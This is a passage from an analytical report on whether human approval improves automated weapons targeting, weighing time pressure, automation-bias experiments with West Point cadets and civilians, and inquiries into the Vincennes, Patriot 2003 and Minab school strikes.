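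The most obvious objection to requiring human approval is that there may be too little time for it. If the 68 recommendations arrived within ten minutes, a single operator would have less than nine seconds for each. CNA (2018), a non-profit American research organisation, notes that supersonic sea-skimming missiles leave very little time to react, and that autonomous identification would improve the defence against them.

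A mass attack also reduces the benefit of human approval. Suppose 90 of 100 contacts are hostile and the system has the same error rates as before. It would flag about 86 hostile contacts and an average of 0.5 harmless ones. An operator who still rejects 10% of correct recommendations and 90% of wrong ones would let through an average of between eight and nine flagged attackers, and would spare a harmless contact in fewer than half of such attacks. A sensible operator would approve more readily once the attack had begun, but would then change very few decisions.

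Rejections can also lead to deaths outside a mass attack. In the original example, the operator with independent evidence spares 44 harmless contacts but lets two hostile ones through. This is worthwhile unless failing to engage a hostile contact is more than about 23 times as bad as engaging a harmless one. It could be that much worse if the hostile contacts are missiles aimed at a crew of hundreds and the harmless ones are empty drones, but hardly if the harmless ones are airliners.

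More time doesn't always help much, either. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) models an operator who classifies targets that may soon disappear. The operator's accuracy improves with time and then levels off, so eventually the gain in accuracy from waiting no longer makes up for the risk of losing the target. The accuracy curves are assumptions about types of operator, so they don't establish how many seconds a real crew needs.

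Attackers also sometimes set the time limit themselves. A defender facing an incoming missile has no choice, but a force planning strikes can usually decide how many targets to generate in an hour. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For planned strikes, that mismatch may be a reason to slow down, but it is a weak argument for removing the person.

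### People misidentify targets too

CNA's main objection is that human control of the trigger has often failed. It attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, where troops deliberately attacked people they mistook for legitimate targets. In Kunar in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw people on a nearby ridge, one apparently carrying a weapon. Their commander approved an attack. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four. The commander's approval did little to improve the decision because the commander relied on the soldiers' observations and presumably shared their expectation of another attack.

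In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew watched a convoy for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present. There was plenty of time, but this information didn't reach the ground force that had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters attacked the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties.

These cases show that a human decision doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but not that it makes no difference. CNA's figure is a share of casualties, not the proportion of human decisions that were wrong, and it leaves out the attacks that people refused to make. In the example, an investigator who studied only the harmless contacts that the ship had engaged would find the five mistakes that the better operator approved and miss the 44 that the operator prevented.

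CNA recommends exercising more judgement before the trigger decision. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan paid more attention to the risk to civilians when planning operations, and used surveillance to learn what normal activity in an area looked like. It then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. A US Army War College Press (2026) monograph similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement process, and to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

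That is sensible advice, but the Afghan record doesn't show that earlier judgement can replace the final decision, since people still made that decision. Suppose better preparation halves the number of wrong recommendations in the example. Then 44% of engagements are correct without an operator, compared with 87% with the operator who has independent evidence. Combining preparation and approval works well here, and neither alone is enough to reach 90%.

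CNA also cites a study that found ten times as many civilian casualty incidents per drone strike as per strike by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. It attributes the difference to a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information. People controlled the weapons on both kinds of aircraft, so the presence of a human cannot explain the difference. The drones' good sensors were not enough to prevent the higher rate of incidents.

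Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that responsibly designed autonomous weapons, used by experienced operators, could make the use of force more ethical. This could be true if the weapons made fewer mistakes than people do in the same conditions, but that needs evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that harm to civilians increased, with no evidence that the AI reduced it. This finding counts against assuming that adding AI makes targeting more accurate, although the increase may have had other causes. It does not test autonomous weapons, because Maven supports human decisions.

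### The case for requiring approval

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the opposite case through a veteran's account of his own mistake. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

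Ramos still wants a human to make such decisions, because close combat requires judgement about intent and context. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that a soldier can weigh social cues that a computer cannot. He writes that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have helped, but that it should only inform the decision.

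The incident itself only weakly supports this. Ramos had three sources that agreed, but if the intercepts led the snipers and machine gunners to expect an enemy, their reports were not independent. In that case, he was in much the same position as an operator whose display has counted one piece of evidence three times. His judgement didn't correct the error, and it is unclear whether another person's would have.

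Context is still a strong argument for human approval when people have information that the system lacks. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots noticed brightly coloured clothes typical of Afghan women and stopped firing. They stopped too late for many of the victims, but a weapon that couldn't interpret the clothes might have kept firing. The pilots had new evidence, time to act on it, and the freedom to stop.

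At a UN meeting in 2017, an observer worried that an autonomous weapon would fail to recognise that an apparent combatant was mentally ill. People don't always recognise this either. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan killed people on several occasions who seemed to be a threat and were only later found to be mentally ill or impaired.

A human's approval may also improve the decision when an object is of a type new to the system. If a new type of civilian drone appears, the system may flag every one as hostile, and an operator who recognises it can reject those recommendations. This helps only if the operator revises a mistaken classification sooner than the model does. The air defence personnel whom Liebhaber and Feher studied seldom seemed to do so.

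The human advantage may also shrink. Ramos's belief that AI "structurally cannot" replace people in close combat is a prediction about a technology that is changing quickly. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) warned that basing a regulation or ban on the technology of the day would be a major problem. A more durable rule would require human approval wherever tests show that operators reject enough of the system's mistakes, and would require the tests to be repeated as the system changes.

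The proportion of harmless contacts among those the system flags is a better guide to when human approval helps than whether the fight is in the air or on a street. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace, and CNA likewise suggests starting with easier environments. But in the example, which is set in the air, 980 of the 1,000 contacts are harmless, and a weapon that fired without approval would hit 49 of them.

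Another argument for human approval applies even if approval does not make decisions more accurate. After the mistake, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) argues that replacing people in a role that has rested on human judgement is a morally weighty change in itself, whether or not machines "decide" as humans do. On this view, something would be missing even if a weapon were perfectly accurate, because nobody would have judged that this particular person should die.

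The operator with only the display doesn't supply that judgement either. Douer and Meyer describe an operator in an isolated room who authorises a shot by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. With that human in the loop, the ship in the example would still engage all 49 harmless contacts, and the operator could not explain why any of them had seemed hostile. Blaming the operator would be unfair and could distract investigators from the people who chose the threshold, built the model and decided that pressing a button was enough human involvement.

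## What do experiments show about people who receive automated advice under time pressure?

The previous section's example used invented rates, with operators approving 90% of correct recommendations and either 10% or 90% of wrong ones. Researchers have measured real rates in experiments where people judge something, receive advice and can then change their answer. Future army officers have taken part in one of these experiments, in which people judge whether military aircraft are friendly or hostile.

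### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had three features to go by: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

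After answering, participants read the verdict of a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still in testing and training. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

Whether the advice was right was random. Half of the versions with advice gave the correct answer and half gave the wrong one, so every adviser, including the one described as "extensively tested", was right about half the time. Participants could not tell this from the description.

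Across the nine countries, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as support for their theory that complete novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and those with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

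The curve is weaker evidence for that theory than it looks. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall at the end shows that knowledgeable people relied on AI less, but not whether they relied on it more wisely. The fall is also based on few people. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

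In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they also looked at whether the advice was right.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer for themselves.

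| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 such trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. Only wrong advice can mislead, and the advice was wrong about half the time, so the chance that wrong advice misleads someone is roughly double these rates, or about 8% and 18%.

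The last row of the table comes from a regression on the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and views of AI. Its estimates are almost the same as the doubled rates. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it depends on only 20 errors by cadets.

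These rates include people whose first answer was already wrong, so wrong advice could only confirm it. The civilians scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between two options. The cadets presumably gave more correct first answers and still changed fewer of them to wrong ones, so their real advantage may be larger than the table shows.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues count participants as following advice only if they switch to it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it therefore seems to count as rejecting correct advice. The totals are hard to explain any other way. Cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 trials, and the analysis counts 229 rejections. If all 229 had been real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong almost 90% of the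 time, on a task where they had just scored 77%.

If the cadets did as well in the timed rounds as in practice, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258 trials. Even if they had kept that answer every time, those cases would make up 11% of the analysed trials, not 44%. Time pressure may have made their first answers worse, but surely not by enough to explain the difference.

So the experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that people discount correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. It also doesn't show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms. On the same rough assumptions, the cadets accepted correct advice in about half of the cases where they needed it, and the civilians in about a fifth. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Rejecting correct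 output can be deadly, and they cite the USS Vincennes, discussed in the next section, as an example. But this experiment provides little evidence of how often people reject correct output.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets harder to mislead. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but they were also more doubtful of its accuracy. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

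But the regression does not directly support this explanation. AI background, opinions about AI and practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, but being a cadet did. The reason could be the cadets' training, the academy's selection of applicants, or how seriously the cadets took the exercise.

The last possibility, a difference in motivation, deserves more attention than it gets. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that many demonstrations of automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker automation bias or none. Cadets, unlike civilians filling in a survey, expect to make decisions like these in their careers. If motivation explains much of the gap, the civilians' 18% is a poor guide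 to serving operators, who presumably care about the outcome at least as much as the cadets did.

The two groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task doesn't depend on technology. That is true of recognising a wing, but less true of deciding whether to believe an AI.

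Cadets seemed to show good judgement in one respect, changing their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" as when it was described as still in testing. They treated human and AI advisers much the same. The matched civilians barely responded to the description. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the claims about it are true, but it didn't help the cadets in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were guessing. A vendor could also exploit this habit by exaggerating its claims.

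A cadet looking at a still picture is also in a very different position from an officer following a moving track, with a dozen other tracks on the screen and lives at risk. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He sees the result as a sign that training could reduce automation bias, which seems a fair reading if it is treated only as a possibility.

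### Time pressure by itself

Everyone in the aircraft experiment was short of time, so it can't show how time pressure affected them. People in the nine-country sample changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a tighter time limit with better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last, when participants may have been tired or bored. According to the published design, the time limit applied to identifying the aircraft, so participants may have had longer to think about the advice.

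*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes a small experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that came closer to isolating the effect of time pressure. Sixteen people, mostly students, planned a missile strike by assigning missiles from several ships to a list of missions. Some constraints were absolute, such as a mission's need for a particular warhead, and others were preferences, such as serving high-priority missions first. Participants could assign the missiles by hand or press a button for a computer-generated plan, which always met the absolute constraints but usually wasn't the best plan available.

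Each participant did the task twice. In the calm version they had five minutes. The other version began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the priorities of all the missions, which left a minute and a half to plan again. The odds of making more use of the automated planner were about twice as high in this version (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). The quality of the plans did not differ significantly.

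This supports the common assumption that people under pressure rely on automation, but not that doing so is a mistake. The best plan in the pressured version came from a participant who considered the algorithm good enough, let it produce a plan and then improved a pair of assignments by hand. Pressure can also keep people from using help they would have wanted. Other participants refused to use an algorithm that the researchers had described as imperfect, and several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight.

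However, the automated planner was never badly wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure automation bias. The change of orders also added confusion, not just haste. A crew under sudden attack faces both, but measuring the effect of having less time requires separating them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists assessed tissue samples with and without AI support, sometimes under time pressure, and some of the AI's advice was wrong. Time pressure clearly hurt their performance when they worked alone, and less so when they had the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* puts the frequency of automation bias at about 7%, counting only errors that the AI's suggestion caused. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it may have made them more severe.

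This is weak evidence that haste is harmless. The researchers note that they had few cases of automation bias to compare and that the simulated pressure may have differed from real time pressure. A pathologist with a deadline also has much more time than the crew of a destroyer facing an incoming missile. Still, the result counts against assuming that a short deadline alone makes people follow a machine blindly.

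### First judgements and the order of evidence

The pathologists tended to keep their initial assessment when the AI contradicted it, whether or not the AI was right. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a first figure or impression when making a final judgement. In the pathology and aircraft experiments, people formed their own view before they saw the advice, so they could anchor on that view.

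An operator watching a live display may see the machine's probability before looking at the track, and may then anchor on that figure rather than on their own judgment. Experiments in which people answer before seeing the advice could therefore overstate how independent, and how stubborn, operators would be on the ship.

Evidence on a ship also arrives piece by piece. The order doesn't affect the answer Bayes' rule gives, but it can change people's judgments. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested officers who operated the Patriot, a ground-based air defence missile system, in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under some conditions, the officers identified an aircraft differently, and took different action against it, when they received the same information in a different order.

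Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports that the latest piece of information dominates people's judgment unless they can explain it away, in which case the earlier evidence dominates. The effect appeared in both individuals and two-person teams, so adding a second person doesn't reliably remove it.

In a made-up example, an aircraft leaves the corridor reserved for friendly flights and then gives the correct electronic reply. An officer who already suspects it might decide that the enemy has captured the codes. If the aircraft replies correctly before it leaves the corridor, the same officer might decide that a friendly pilot has a damaged compass. Both explanations are reasonable, but the officer reaches opposite conclusions from the same two facts because they arrived in a different order.

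Sometimes the order of the facts is informative. An aircraft that switches on a targeting radar after a warning may deserve more suspicion than one that switches it off. Simply multiplying likelihood ratios ignores this, so an officer who responds to the order isn't always making a mistake. But in Adelman's account, the order changes how officers interpret each fact.

A running probability might correct this tendency, because the software retains early evidence as fully as late evidence, but it might also create a new version of the problem. With the three readings from the earlier example in their original order, the display goes from 2% to 16%, 44% and 79%. If the suspicious radar emission comes first and the missing reply last, it goes from 2% to 9%, 29% and 79%. The final number is the same, but the last jump is 50 points instead of 35, and an operator might well find the aircraft more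 alarming after the second sequence.

None of the experiments in this section puts a continuously updated probability in front of serving operators and measures whether they engage the right contacts. Adelman's research used serving operators, simulators and evidence presented in sequence, but it examined the order of the information, not a displayed probability. The aircraft experiment included time limits and wrong advice, but the adviser gave a single verdict, "friendly" or "enemy", with no number and no updates. Any figure for how operators would respond to the display in this report's example is therefore an extrapolation.

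### The effort of disagreeing

Operators might approve recommendations more often when approving takes one button and refusing means typing a reason or calling the captain, simply because approving is less work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this mechanism with 2,784 people in the United States on a task unrelated to weapons. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

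Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. This small extra task made them reject fewer suggestions and accept more wrong values.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accurately cites this result as evidence of automation bias, but omits that participants who had to supply a correction also rejected fewer correct suggestions and were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in the fuller statistical analysis. The extra effort seems to have discouraged careless objections as well as good ones.

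Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. In the experiment, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, and all mistakes counted equally. On the ship in the previous section, 49 of the 68 recommendations to engage were wrong. The operator with independent evidence refused 44 of those, along with two correct ones. If a tedious refusal procedure led the operator to refuse a tenth fewer of each, the ship would engage, on average, about four more harmless contacts and 0.2 more hostile ones. Requiring a crew to justify every refusal but no approval would therefore protect the crew very little and kill more people who posed no threat.

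Beck and colleagues also varied the kind of error in the suggestions. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of real numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen.

This last result may matter most for the display on the ship. An operator can probably notice that the altitude next to a track doesn't match the altitude on the radar. A prior from the wrong theatre, or two readings with a shared cause, is more like an error about the rules, because nothing else on the screen contradicts it. Trained operators should do better than the participants, who were not experts. But the participants spent close to a minute on each table, far longer than an air defence crew may have.

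Among the participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics also tended to reject more correct suggestions, which did little harm in an experiment where most of the suggestions were wrong. With a system that is usually right, the same habit could easily do more harm than good, so the result doesn't show that a navy needs sceptics at every console. Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already trying, or because the bonus was small and few could win it.

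### When the system is nearly always right

People learn from experience how much checking a system needs, so a more accurate system can make them less careful. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that participants made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

It is partly sensible to check a system less when it is usually right. If a check takes 30 seconds and half of the recommendations are wrong, an operator finds an error every minute on average. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes 50 minutes. People don't stay equally alert in both situations, and most organisations wouldn't pay them to. But preventing a mistaken engagement may be worth far more than 50 minutes of someone's time, and an operator who has never seen the system fail may not recognise that.

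More automation bias doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. Suppose one system makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and the operator accepts 10% of them, while a better system makes 10 in 1,000 and the operator accepts 40%. The operator is four times as likely to accept a wrong recommendation from the better system, but accepts only 4 of them instead of 10. A force that compared the systems only by the share of errors its crews caught would choose the worse one.

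It's less clear how quickly such trust forms. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, expecting this to affect how participants treated the rest, but it made no meaningful difference. That is mildly reassuring for a crew whose system happens to do well on its first day, but three tables in one short session can't show what happens after months of correct recommendations. The aircraft experiment can't show this either, because it lasted a median of 12 minutes for the cadets. Its advisers were also right only half the time, so if constant accuracy makes people stop checking, the 8.3% for cadets could be too low for a system that is consistently right.

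The experiment also didn't test whether people miss things because the system didn't flag them, which may be the more dangerous form of over-reliance. Participants always received a verdict before they could change their answer, so the experiment couldn't show how they would act without one. In the previous section's example, the system flags 68 contacts and doesn't flag the other 932, one of which is hostile. An operator who reviews only the flagged contacts will miss it, even if every review is correct, and operators have less reason to check the others when the flags have been more reliable.

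## What happened when people supervised such systems in combat?

In combat, nobody controls how often the machine is right, as researchers can in an experiment. Nobody writes up the uneventful decisions either, so most of the public evidence comes from inquiries into disasters. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026.

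### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that automated functions such as classifying targets and pairing them with weapons. Ding's *Machine Failing* reconstructs the events from the official inquiry (the Fogarty report), declassified documents, and interviews with people who built and tested such systems.

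When an aircraft appeared on the radar, Aegis's altitude readings correctly showed that it was climbing, as an airliner would. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar. The ship launched two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

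Mistaking a climb for a descent can greatly change the estimated probability that an aircraft is hostile. In this report's invented example, a closing, descending path has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the three readings together give a 79% probability that the aircraft is hostile. If the aircraft were climbing instead, and a closing, climbing path had a ratio of 0.5, the probability would be only about a third.

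The official investigation and the congressional hearings identified human error as the main cause. They also pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which a trained team unconsciously ignores or misreads evidence that doesn't fit the event it expects, in this case an Iranian air attack. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite the Vincennes as an example of people rejecting correct output, which would mean the crew should have trusted the machine more.

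It isn't clear that anyone on the Vincennes saw that the aircraft was climbing, so we can't assume the crew rejected correct output. The Aegis display didn't show how fast altitude was changing. To find out whether an aircraft was going up or down, controllers had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. An operator might also have read the range as the altitude, and the range to an approaching aircraft keeps falling even while it climbs.

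A third explanation involves track numbers. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, while the USS Sides, which was operating with the Vincennes, had entered it as 4131. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131. Moments later, 4474 belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If crew members then asked for an update on 4474, they got correct figures for the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. In that case they did believe the system, but mistook those figures for the airliner's.

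Ding argues that the designers should have foreseen the risk of reassigning track numbers automatically, or at least had the system alert the operator when it happened, in reply to accounts that call this a freak occurrence. The criticism seems fair, since only the track number connects a spoken question to a particular aircraft.

Expectation may have played a role under any of these explanations. An officer who expects an attack is less likely to question a report that the aircraft is descending. Later analyses that Ding cites put more weight on information overload and awkward displays than on collective bias, but overload probably makes people rely more on what they already expect. The best evidence of aversion to the computer concerns the tactical officer, whom a Newsweek investigation described as uncomfortable with computers. A fellow officer said the tactical officer used his screen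 as a place for sticky notes. That suggests neglect of the display more than a considered rejection of what it showed.

### How the Navy bought the display

Ding traces the missing indicator to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of the equipment. He pushed for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing, and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. RCA was developing the software by the "waterfall" method, in which engineers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence. Users mostly try the system at the end, when changing the design is expensive. Jaffe says the company sent the Navy a requirements document and got one meeting of a few hours in return.

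Jaffe's account is a recollection by someone whose advice the company had rejected, so hindsight may have sharpened it. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, doesn't have this weakness. It was published three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews before it, in March 1988. They found that crews in Aegis sea trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the threats, because threats came only from a predictable area and other events gave them away. Such trials can test whether a crew can hit a target, but they are a poor test of whether it can recognise an airliner. The auditors' criticism was of the testing, however, and Ding doesn't cite them on the altitude display.

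By Ding's count, the 153-page official report refers to the captain, Will Rogers, more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. That indicates where the investigators looked, though it can't establish what caused the accident. The display may have made the mistake much easier to commit, but other Aegis ships presumably had the same display and didn't shoot down airliners, so something about this crew or that morning must also have contributed.

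### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which a human must approve each engagement (human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the system engages unless a human stops it (human on the loop).

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of work on the Patriot missile system as a psychologist, most recently at the Army Research Laboratory. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few innocent objects. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and the Army initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to take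 part in each step. The crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war very confident in that mode.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and would have threatened the battery. The Patriot's crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry that Ding cites, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

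Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Little more than a week later, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

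Hawley's earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), describes the F/A-18 simply as an aircraft that the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for designing safeguards. If the track was false, as the later account describes, the F/A-18 was not the contact on the screen, and a crew could have checked the identity of every aircraft it was following and still have launched.

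### What 18% measures

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were the shootdowns, so Hawley reports a friendly-fire rate of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. The third is an incident in which the Patriot didn't fire, but an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar had locked on to him.

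The 18% is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. Even if the engagements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%. The figure is also the share of engagements that were mistaken, not the chance that Patriot would fire on a passing friendly aircraft. If 10,000 friendly flights had crossed the batteries' coverage and the system had wrongly engaged one in 5,000, the result would be two shootdowns, which alongside nine real missiles gives the same 18%. As in the earlier ship examples, a low error rate can still produce a large share of mistaken engagements when most contacts are harmless.

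### Trained to trust the system

Major General Michael Vane, the commander who asked Hawley to investigate, was worried about "absolute trust in automation" among the crews. Hawley's team found that the Army had largely taught them that trust. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the information didn't reach training or procedures. Unit culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted mostly of drills with a known right answer, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

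The board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight, when it thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. He had warned the Army about these risks in a paper written in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument but didn't devise it to fit the accidents.

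His best-known conclusion is that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". In automatic mode this is true almost by definition, because a crew that never stops a launch has no effect on the outcome, and its responsibility is zero on Douer and Meyer's measure.

The maxim fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. In the latter, people had deliberately put themselves in the process, and a human order triggered the launch. The director had control but misunderstood what his order would do, or forgot it under pressure. Training or a launcher that required a separate order to fire could plausibly have prevented that mistake.

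Ding doubts that more experience would have reduced the risk much, because operators had so little time and information to overrule a classification. This is persuasive in the Tornado case, since a better-trained crew would have known that the system could be wrong, but not whether it was wrong this time. Hawley ends up close to this view. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for such a job, and that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects unreasonable to expect of people. If so, better training is only a partial answer to his own maxim.

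After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically approved. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave no time for such a request, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from the fight. No more missiles came. In 1991, a Patriot battery had made the opposite error when it failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. Its software had lost precision during long, continuous operation. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

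### How far the acquisition argument goes

Patriot's development followed the same pattern. Raytheon, the main contractor, used the waterfall method. A Defense Science Board task force found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that training exercises had already exposed this. The task force remained "puzzled" why nobody had produced a robust fix. Ding concludes that decisions made years earlier set the crews up to fail.

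This convincingly explains where these particular flaws came from, but it is weaker as a general explanation of accidents. Ding himself says that military software was typically developed with the waterfall method, so systems that never shot down friendly aircraft presumably were too. His main contrasting case is flight-planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its engineers fixed an outage within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was one mission, and the software fired no weapons.

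### The Minab school strike, 2026

American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that they were using the Maven Smart System to help select targets in that campaign. In the Minab strike, no operator was watching a probability rise.

The military's records described the school site as a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the people who approved the strike apparently believed that. They had more time than any air defence crew. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a fixed site like this would normally come from a list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would check it again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. The strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran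 war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) gives 123 children, while Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults.

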